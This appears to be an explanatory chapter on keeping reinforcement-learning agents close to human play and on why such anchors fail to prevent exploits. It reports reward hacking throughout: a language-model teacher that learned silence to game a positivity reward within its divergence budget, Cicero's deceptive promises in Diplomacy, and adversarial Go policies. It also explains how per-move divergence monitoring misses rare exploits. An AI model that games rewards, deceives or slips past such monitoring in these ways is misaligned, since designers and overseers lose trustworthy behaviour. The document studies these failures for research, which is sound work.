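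*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used the method in self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a program but not which one.

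| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with anchor weights of 0.01 and 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with anchor weights of 0.0001 and 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Games against clones, with no anchor on its own play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

The ranks use Elo ratings and cover the 43 human and artificial players who played at least five games. A player's score depends on its share of the supply centres, and the average is one-seventh, or 14.3 percent. DORA had achieved superhuman results in a two-player version of Diplomacy but was slightly below average in this tournament.

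Each agent played only 50 games, so its score has a standard error of three or four points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that this is too imprecise to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much too large to be due to chance. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

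An agent that starts from human play can still drift away from it during training. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent, DNVI, by self-play that started from a clone of human play but was not anchored to it afterwards. As training went on, both DNVI and DORA became worse at predicting human moves. They also did much worse than Diplodocus against human-like opponents. Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

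Diplodocus generally used a weaker anchor for its own play than for its model of the other players. During a game, it assumed that each player had a weight between 0.0001 and 0.1, so that some would play much like the clone and others would mostly pursue their score. It chose its own orders with a weight of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it used 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more like people's. The anchor mainly helped it predict the other players, and it chose its own orders in response to those predictions.

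### Partners and other drivers

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same ideas to the cooperative card game Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. The usual way to train an agent to play with people is to train a model to imitate human play, then train the agent to score well with that model. But the model responds more or less arbitrarily to unfamiliar play. The agent may exploit this by finding odd moves that happen to make the model play better but would only confuse a person.

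Hu and colleagues cloned the players in about 235,000 online games and made three changes to the usual method:

- They used anchored search to produce models of people at several levels of skill, since the clone alone was a poor model of experts.
- They trained the agent with these models and added λ ln τ(a) to the value of each move when choosing, with λ at 0.1. The agent therefore prefers a common human move when two moves are worth nearly the same.
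- They added a search during play, which stays close to the trained agent except where it predicts a serious mistake.

A group of 56 people with mixed experience each played with the new agent, an agent trained in the usual way and a human expert they didn't know. Out of 25 points, they averaged 17.2 with the new agent, 16.7 with the other agent and 14.5 with the expert. The difference between the two agents was too small to show that either was better. Experts then played repeated games with both agents, and averaged 22.2 points with the new one and 21.2 with the other. They got perfect scores in 32 percent of games with the new agent and 23 percent with the other. Even these differences fall just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the experiments suggest only a modest benefit. The agent trained in the usual way had averaged 23.2 with its clone, which was a weaker player than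 the experts.

The weight λ has to be large enough to keep the agent close to the human clone it started from. In Hanabi experiments for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), agents trained with λ at 0 or 0.01 moved far from their clone, while larger weights prevented this.

An anchor may need surprisingly little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play, using as the anchor a clone trained on as little as ten minutes of human driving. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. It did not cover driving customs, and cars trained on it alone sometimes pushed through narrow gaps where an anchored car would wait.

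In the main test, one simulated car drove among recordings of real traffic. It caused a collision in 2.1 percent of trials without an anchor, and in 0.7 percent with an anchor based on 30 minutes of driving. A leading imitation method caused collisions in 1.6 percent of trials after learning from 52 days of driving. But the anchored car left the road in 1.4 percent of trials, compared with 0.6 percent for the unanchored car, so the overall success rate hardly changed. Because the recorded drivers couldn't react to the car, the test is an imperfect measure of coordination.

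### Finding strategies in StarCraft and Minecraft

In other projects, keeping the agent close to a human policy mainly helps it explore. A StarCraft player who has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first after switching to aircraft, because building and using them well takes thousands of coordinated steps. An agent learning by trial and error is very unlikely to get through that stage, but it can learn from human games that the strategy exists.

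AlphaStar's training started from the clone and penalized the agent throughout for departing from it. The program also drew strategies from recorded human games, each described by the first 20 buildings and units a player had made and by everything the player had made or used by the end. In some training games, the agent earned extra reward for following one of these strategies. Its main reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

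Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map to measure how much each part contributed. On their rating scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the easiest built-in opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Clone without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1020 |
| The same with a penalty for departing from the clone | 1400 |
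| The same with human strategies to follow | 1540 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty raised the clone's rating by only 84 points. Adding the penalty raised it by another 380, a lead that means winning about nine games in ten under the standard rating formula. After 44 days of training, the full version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players.

Baker and colleagues found an even stronger effect in Minecraft. Their agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and earned rewards for the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe. Chopping a single log takes about 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, so an agent starting from random play earned almost no reward. An agent that started from a clone of early-game play, with a KL penalty, made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of its ten-minute games, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5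 percent. People with the same goal did these in 57, 15 and 12 percent of games.

Without the penalty, the agent learned to collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables, and then stopped improving. Baker and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The clone's training data included people using furnaces, for example, but the agent gets no reward for that knowledge until it has learned to mine. By then, without the penalty to preserve the knowledge, training on the earlier steps may have erased it.

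*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned a simulation of Minecraft from recordings and practised inside it. During this practice, a KL penalty kept the agent's policy close to a frozen clone of human play. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game in training. The penalty may also help by keeping the agent away from situations that people never recorded, where the simulation is probably least accurate and the agent could learn to exploit its errors.

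*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirror, an agent that follows human examples without a reward or a KL penalty. One network, trained on videos of people playing, predicts what the screen should show next if the task is going well. A second network works out which keys and mouse movements would produce that picture. It learns what its actions do from every attempt, even when the result doesn't match the prediction. Mirror was the first agent to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft without rewards or recordings of people's key presses. A version trained on such recordings, with no practice in the game, obtained diamonds in 5.5 percent of games, compared with 0.7 percent for Dreamer 4.

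Mirror gets no reward for the task, so it has no score to inflate. But it also isn't rewarded for improving on the play that the video network predicts, so designers who want better play would need to add a reward, which would make reward hacking possible.

### The anchor as a restraint

Designers can also use an anchor to keep an agent away from tactics they would reject, which is one of its main uses in language models. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers usually penalise a model's KL divergence from an earlier version of itself so that it doesn't exploit errors in its reward model. If the earlier version gave the next word a probability of 0.05 and the new one gives it 0.5, the penalty for choosing that word is ln 10, or about 2.3, times the penalty's weight.

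There is less evidence of restraint in games. AlphaStar could aim at places outside its camera view more accurately than a person can, and could select groups of units more freely. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, and attribute this to what it had learned from people. But they give only ratings for the versions without human data, so it is unclear whether those versions behaved differently. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), a smaller StarCraft II project, compared three training schemes. The one without a KL penalty produced the most unusual strategy, presumably because it lacked the penalty, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

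An anchor that works well for exploration or coordination may do little to restrain the agent. For exploration, the designer could in principle remove the anchor once the agent has found the strategies it needs. For coordination, it can be enough for the agent to expect others to play like humans. To restrain the agent, the anchor must have substantial weight in the agent's own choices whenever it plays.

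Diplodocus shows how much these requirements can differ. At its usual weight of 0.0001, an order that people choose 700 times less often than another becomes equally attractive with an advantage of only 0.0001 × 6.55, less than a tenth of a percentage point of the final score. The agent was still somewhat restrained, because it considered only about 30 sets of orders per turn, and these came from a network also trained with larger weights. But a tactic on that list would have faced almost no penalty for being unlike human play.

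A larger weight would restrain the agent more and weaken its play. When Jacob and colleagues set λ at 0.1 in Diplomacy, their program still outscored the clone, but by less than at 0.001. In the three-move example, raising λ from 0.05 to 0.2 nearly eliminates the exploit and lowers the chance of winning from 0.88 to 0.52, which is about the same as a person's.

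## Why closeness to human play does not rule out exploits

A studio might accept the weaker play that comes with a heavy anchor if it could then be sure that the agent would play as intended. The case for being sure needs four premises:

1. The people in the recordings played as the designers intended.
2. The clone reproduces their play, even in situations that none of them faced.
3. An agent with a small divergence from the clone behaves much as the clone does.
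4. The penalty for departing from the clone is larger than anything an exploit can gain.

If all four held, the agent would have nothing to gain from an exploit, and the people it resembles would not have used one either. Any of the four can fail while the others hold.

### Faults copied from people

The clearest failure of the first premise comes from Forza Motorsport, a racing series by Turn 10 Studios. According to Wccftech, its computer-controlled drivers, called Drivatars, once tried to reproduce how the people on a player's friends list had driven in earlier races. Creative director Chris Esaki explains in GamerMatters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won't Learn How To Drive* that this works well only if most players drive cleanly. Many didn't, since the games did little to punish cutting corners or ramming, and Turn 10 had to add a setting that limited the Drivatars' aggression.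 The Drivatars learned rough driving from the players they imitated, whereas GT Sophy had learned it from loopholes in its reward.

For the next game, the studio removed the imitation and trained the drivers to be fast instead. Forza's website says the studio also needed to reduce aggressive driving. But Video Games Chronicle's *Turn 10 addresses complaints about Forza Motorsport progression, AI and race regulations* reports that "overly aggressive AI" was still among the studio's priorities for early 2024. So imitation was probably only one cause of the aggression.

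A better-known example, from StarCraft II, is much weaker evidence. AlphaStar began by imitating human games (DeepMind, 2019), and human players click far more than they need to. After AlphaStar beat two professionals, an online post argued that it had copied this habit, that DeepMind therefore had to set a generous speed limit to leave room for the wasted clicks, and that AlphaStar used this allowance to fight at superhuman speed. A reader commenting on *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* objected that the post's author admitted to speculating when anyone could have checked the published replays.

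Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared AlphaStar's bursts of speed with those of human players. In one game, the professional MaNa averaged 270 actions a minute and AlphaStar only 180. MaNa's fastest bursts came early, when he flicked between his workers and his main building for no obvious reason, while AlphaStar's came in battle. Six times, AlphaStar averaged over 500 actions a minute in combat for more than five seconds, without any surplus clicking. Korzekwa found no person who clearly exceeded 450 in combat. The habit of surplus clicking, which AlphaStar copied from recordings of human games, might still have influenced where DeepMind set the speed limit, but nobody has shown that it did. AlphaStar can't have copied the bursts from the recordings, because no one in them played like that. Vinyals and colleagues gave the later version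 of AlphaStar limits that kept its peak speed well below that of people, and a professional player approved the limits.

Meta built Cicero in 2022 to play the version of Diplomacy in which players talk. Its language model learned from the messages of human players, who often lie. Meta's researchers wanted Cicero to be largely honest, so they tied each message to the moves it was planning at the time. In a later survey of deception by AI systems, Peter Park and colleagues argued that Cicero had learned to deceive anyway. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to help England defend it.

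The researchers said such cases arose because Cicero's plans sometimes changed after it had sent a message. That explains many broken promises but not this one, because Cicero reached its agreement with Germany before making the promise. Meta said publicly that Cicero was purely a research project, trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use Cicero in products. It is unclear whether Cicero's false promises came from imitating people or from its own planning. Lying is also legal in Diplomacy and most players expect it, so it counts as a fault only because the designers had asked for honesty.

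Designers can leave games with ramming or lying out of the recordings. This removes only the faults they have recognised.

### What a clone can't rule out

Even if the people in the recordings never did anything wrong, the clone is only an estimate of them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the two stages of training put the model being trained on opposite sides of the KL divergence. Cloning keeps KL(people‖clone) small, which mainly stops the clone from ruling out things that people do. Anchoring keeps KL(agent‖clone) small, but neither constraint limits KL(agent‖people).

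For example, suppose people never pause a losing game, but the clone gives pausing a probability of 0.001. This error adds only about 0.001 to the clone's loss in that situation. An agent that copies the clone exactly receives no penalty, but its divergence from people is infinite because it sometimes pauses a losing game and they never do. If the agent gains by pausing, it will pause more often than the clone does.

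More recordings would shrink an error like this in situations that come up often. Cohen and colleagues' main result is about situations that have never come up. They study an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave. Shorter programs start with more weight, each additional bit of length halving it, and the imitator drops hypotheses that the recordings contradict. The argument then goes as follows:

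1. Take any hypothesis H that has predicted people's behaviour well.
2. Choose a simple event that has never happened in the recordings, such as a match that goes past its 500th turn.
3. Construct a second hypothesis, H′, under which people behave exactly as H predicts until the event, and afterwards do whatever earns the most reward.
4. H and H′ have made identical predictions so far, so no recording favours one over the other. H′ is at a disadvantage only because its program is longer, by some number of bits Δ.
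5. When the event happens, hypotheses like H′ therefore still have at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.

An agent that starts maximising reward at that point is doing something to which the imitator assigns a nonzero probability. Its total divergence from then on is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms. If Δ were 20, the divergence over the rest of the game would be at most 13.9 nats, however long the game lasted. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the total penalty would be at most 0.14 of the reward for a win.

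According to the theorem, after any unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward while staying within such a limit. The limit depends mainly on how complicated the event and the reward are to describe, not on how well the people in the recordings behaved or how many recordings there are. More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

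This result does not carry over directly to a real game. Nobody can build the ideal imitator, because it would have to consider every program. The theorem proves that a highly rewarded policy that stays close to the imitator exists, but not that training would find it. The result is alarming only where near-maximal reward is a bad sign, for instance because the agent can get it only through an exploit. However, unprecedented events are common in games, since studios add maps and weapons and an agent can create strange situations itself.

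### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. Their agent played the teacher in a written conversation, and another model, Mixtral, played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Mixtral was also the anchor, and the agent could diverge from it by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats over the conversation, depending on the run.

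The agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Because silence takes up almost no space, the agent could fit many of these rewards into a conversation of limited length. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With a budget of 20 nats, it used much of the budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent could establish the pattern only some of the time.

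A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behavior the anchor would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a shy student with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from the model that imitates them. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the unmodified Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85 percent.

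The experiment supports only part of the theory. In it, an agent chose a simple behaviour that the imitator had not ruled out, then continued it with little penalty. The experiment does not test whether the most rewarding strategies are usually simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The evidence comes from only six trained agents, since the researchers excluded a seventh that had not learned to collect much reward.

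### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to change the imitator. Instead of averaging over its hypotheses, it keeps a set of the most plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in M_\alpha} \nu(a)$$

Here M_α is the set of plausible hypotheses, and a smaller α admits more of them. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a person would attack with probability 0.6 and defend with probability 0.4, and a second predicts 0.3 and 0.7. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it attacks with probability 0.3 and defends with probability 0.4. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do.

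With a small enough α, the set very probably includes the correct hypothesis. If it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of people, and an action that people would never take has probability zero. The imitator also asks for help less and less often.

Nobody has tested this, because neither this imitator nor the ideal one can be built, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend that where mistakes could be catastrophic. The stakes in a game are low enough to try it. The harder problem for a studio is that the agent would have nobody to ask once the game is released, so it would need a safe default, such as a scripted move.

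### Rare moves in long games

The third premise fails even with a perfect clone of human play. Suppose an agent plays exactly like people except for one move per game, an exploit that people would choose with probability 0.001. That move adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the agent's divergence from human play. Averaged over a game of 200 moves, the divergence is only about 0.035 nats per move.

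If people choose the most popular move 70 percent of the time, an agent that always plays it has a divergence from human play of 0.36 per move and about 71 over the game. That is ten times the divergence of the agent that wins every game with an exploit, even though the first agent never does anything unusual. A designer who monitors the average divergence per move would therefore mistakenly worry about the first agent instead of the one using the exploit.

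Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence. When they made the conversations longer without changing the total budget, the divergence per word fell, but the agent with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as before, and the agent with a 20-nat budget was silent more often. Still, the total doesn't show which moves contributed to it. Ten moves in a row that people would each choose half the time also add up to 6.9 nats. Those moves could together form an exploit even though none looks odd on its own.

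The anchor does not distinguish between two ways of playing that people find equally natural. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the reward alone then determines which one the agent favors. With λ at 0.05, if one way has a chance of winning that is higher by 0.45, the agent chooses it about 8,000 times as often as the other, whether or not it is an exploit.

Limiting *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, can be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues proved that under this limit the only actions the agent takes more often than the anchor are those that maximise reward, even if the anchor is a perfect copy of people. If the KL divergence is finite, the agent at least cannot do anything that is impossible for the anchor.

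### A trap made of ordinary stones

One exploit in Go uses legal and fairly ordinary moves that a person can play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the most successful one took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

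This adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent when KataGo explored ten million continuations per move. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it has learned to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

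One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trap by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, normally a hopeless handicap. Other people have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

The expert's games are better evidence against the third premise than the adversary's, because a person chose every move the winner made. By contrast, an anchor might well have discouraged another of Wang and colleagues' adversaries, which tricked KataGo into passing too early and which they call "bizarre". Nobody seems to have measured how likely a clone of Go players would be to make the expert's moves. A useful test would be to add up the improbability of those moves over a whole game and compare it with the total for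 an ordinary game between experts. The first premise is weaker too, because recordings of Go now include games in which people used the trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each of them.

| Defence | Best attack on it | Continuations explored by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
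| Practice from positions that contain the trap | A larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | A crowded board with small groups inside the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each practice-based defence worked well against attacks the program had already seen. But a new attack on the second defence, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games when the defender explored 512 continuations and 4 percent when it explored 4,096. People see only subtle differences between the variants of the trap and find them about equally easy to avoid, whereas the programs had to learn each one separately.

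These experiments concern weaknesses in an opponent, and a studio could equally see the trap in Go as clever play. But an agent trained against a frozen clone of human players is in the same position as Wang and colleagues' adversary. An anchor to human play would discourage only the exploits of the clone that need improbable moves.

### Comparing where agents spend their time

Laidlaw and colleagues respond to the weakness of the third premise by measuring closeness differently. They compare *occupancy measures*, the share of time that each policy spends in each state and on each action:

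$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big]$$

The term in bold is 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

One of their examples is a program that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the usual one at each step takes nearly the same actions, but over time the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Comparing how long patients spend at each glucose level reveals this drift, which comparing actions misses.

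The same comparison would expose the CoastRunners boat, even if each of its turns were one that a person might make. Suppose people spend 1 percent of a race in the lagoon and the boat spends 95 percent there. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to measure the difference with the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{human}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{human}}(s,a)} - 1,$$

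because it grows much faster than KL divergence when an agent spends time where people hardly ever go. Dividing the race into just "lagoon" and "elsewhere", the KL divergence is about 4.2 and the chi-squared divergence about 89.

They also proved a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations that the human policy encounters, and measure improvements over that policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

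$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If r is 0.8, the proxy improves by 2 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, the true reward must improve by at least 1. With the same r and the boat's divergence of 89, the proxy would have to improve by more than 5.7 for the formula to guarantee any true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty based on actions alone can give such a guarantee.

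No formula gives an agent's occupancy measure in a complicated environment, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. The more confidently this network attributes a step to the agent, the larger the penalty for that step. The researchers tested the method on controlling traffic, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. None of these is a video game, and the base policies were chosen to suit each task and did not always imitate people. The table shows the true reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

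| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters in the second row. The usual penalty on actions barely changed the pandemic and insulin results, while the occupancy penalty improved every task and came close to the true reward in the insulin test. However, each result uses the weight that worked best. A designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which weight that is, although the theory gives some guidance and the occupancy penalty worked over a wider range of weights.

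An occupancy penalty is best at detecting exploits that take up much of the agent's time. Suppose an agent triggers a bug once in each 200-step game and wins with it, while people trigger it once in 10,000 steps. The agent spends only 0.5 percent of its time on the bug, and the chi-squared divergence is about 0.24. This exploit decides every game but adds far less to the penalty than the boat's circling.

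In June 2026, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tested occupancy penalties with both kinds of divergence, using ten random starts for each, and found a more general difficulty. When the best legitimate policy was very different from the safe one, any penalty strong enough to stop the reward hacking often blocked the legitimate improvement too. A designer who wants an agent to play much better than people, but without exploits, faces the same problem.

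### Rewards with no upper limit

The fourth premise is that the penalty is large enough. Otherwise, even an accurate measure of closeness does not protect against exploits. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in some cases no penalty is large enough. They treat the proxy reward as the true value of an outcome plus an error, and their result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. It falls at least exponentially in a *light-tailed* distribution and more slowly in a *heavy-tailed* one.

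Suppose the error in human play is heavy-tailed, exceeding t with probability 1/t². An agent can raise its average reward by at least 10 if it produces an error above 100 in one game out of ten, or above 1,000 in one game out of a hundred. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the KL divergence required when human errors are light-tailed, exceeding t with probability e^−t.

| Error exceeds | Agent's share of such games | Divergence, heavy-tailed | Divergence, light-tailed |
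|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the agent needs less divergence for the same gain as it aims for rarer and larger errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can get an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence, while the true value does not improve. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Applying KL divergence to occupancy measures would not help, because the flaw lies in KL divergence itself.

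If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, relaxing the penalty raises the agent's true value without limit, provided that outcomes can be that good. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found that both looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. A policy that used the best example in 1 percent of its answers would have had a divergence of about 13 nats and gained almost nothing. But other researchers have seen true quality fall as language models optimise a learned reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors are related to true value in practice, in which case the improvement would not be guaranteed even when tails are light.

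### What a win-rate reward escapes

A reward paid only for the result of a game can't have heavy tails. No game pays more than a win, so an agent can't make up its gain from a few enormous payouts. To raise its average by 0.4 on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, it has to do better in at least 40 percent of its games, and that requires a noticeable change in behaviour. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives the minimum:

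$$\mathrm{KL} \;\ge\; 2\,(\text{gain})^2$$

A gain of 0.4 requires a divergence of at least 0.32 nats. If a loss counts as −1, the range of scores is twice as wide, and the minimum divergence for the same gain is a quarter as large. Either way, the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur.

An agent can gain from an ordinary exploit even when the divergence is not close to zero. The threshold from the three-move example also applies to whole games. If people use an exploit in a share q of their games and it raises the chance of winning by 0.45, an agent gains by always using it when 0.45 is more than λ ln(1/q). The table gives the rarest exploit worth adopting for three values of the weight λ.

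| Weight λ | Rarest exploit worth adopting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | One game in 90 |
| 0.05 | One game in 8,100 |
| 0.01 | One game in 35 billion billion |

At a weight of 0.01, the agent would profit from a tactic that appears in no recorded game, as long as the clone assigns it even a tiny probability. Diplodocus usually chose its own orders with a weight a hundred times smaller.

The protection against heavy tails is also easy to lose. Atari researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, which limits the reward from a single step but not the total over a long game. The CoastRunners boat could still have circled for as long as the race lasted. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting the average reward instead of each game's reward doesn't work either, because an agent can reach a high average through a few huge rewards while keeping its divergence close to zero. If designers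 add an unbounded preference reward to a win-rate reward, the total is also unbounded.

Limiting a reward can misrepresent what designers want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A designer who only wants the agent to win does not have this problem, because all wins are equally valuable.

### Pessimistic rewards

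Some researchers would rather correct the reward than tie the agent to a fixed policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty keeps an agent where the proxy reward is accurate but also limits what the agent can learn. The paper instead proposes penalising steep gradients during training, which steers the agent towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly. The proxy is more likely to be accurate for these policies.

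*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a reward model to give cautious scores. The method generates up to 64 answers to a question and picks the one that the reward model rates highest. It then adjusts the model to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer's, while still requiring the model to predict people's recorded preferences. This removes high scores that the recorded preferences don't support, while leaving well-supported scores mostly intact.

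They tested the method on a small language model that summarised online posts. The table shows how often another model preferred the small model's summaries to ones written by people.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without an anchor, the ordinary reward model led to reward hacking but the pessimistic one did not, even though the agent trained with it moved far from its starting policy, to a divergence of 114. This is good evidence that an agent can differ greatly from its starting policy without exploiting the reward. The case for switching to the pessimistic model is weaker, because the ordinary model with an anchor did almost as well. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic method had a clearer advantage, scoring 98.3 compared with 91.8.

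In games, pessimism would help most with a learned preference reward, like those that agents hacked in Atari. It can't correct a win-rate reward, because an agent that wins with an exploit has still won, so the reward contains no overestimate to remove.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning*, before an agent learns from a new experience, the program checks whether doing so would lead to worse behaviour, judged by its current estimate of the designers' aims. In the paper's tests, this did about as well as training on the true reward, without needing a safe policy to stay close to. But someone still has to find recordings of play without reward hacking to form the initial estimate, and if that estimate is wrong, the check can entrench the mistake.
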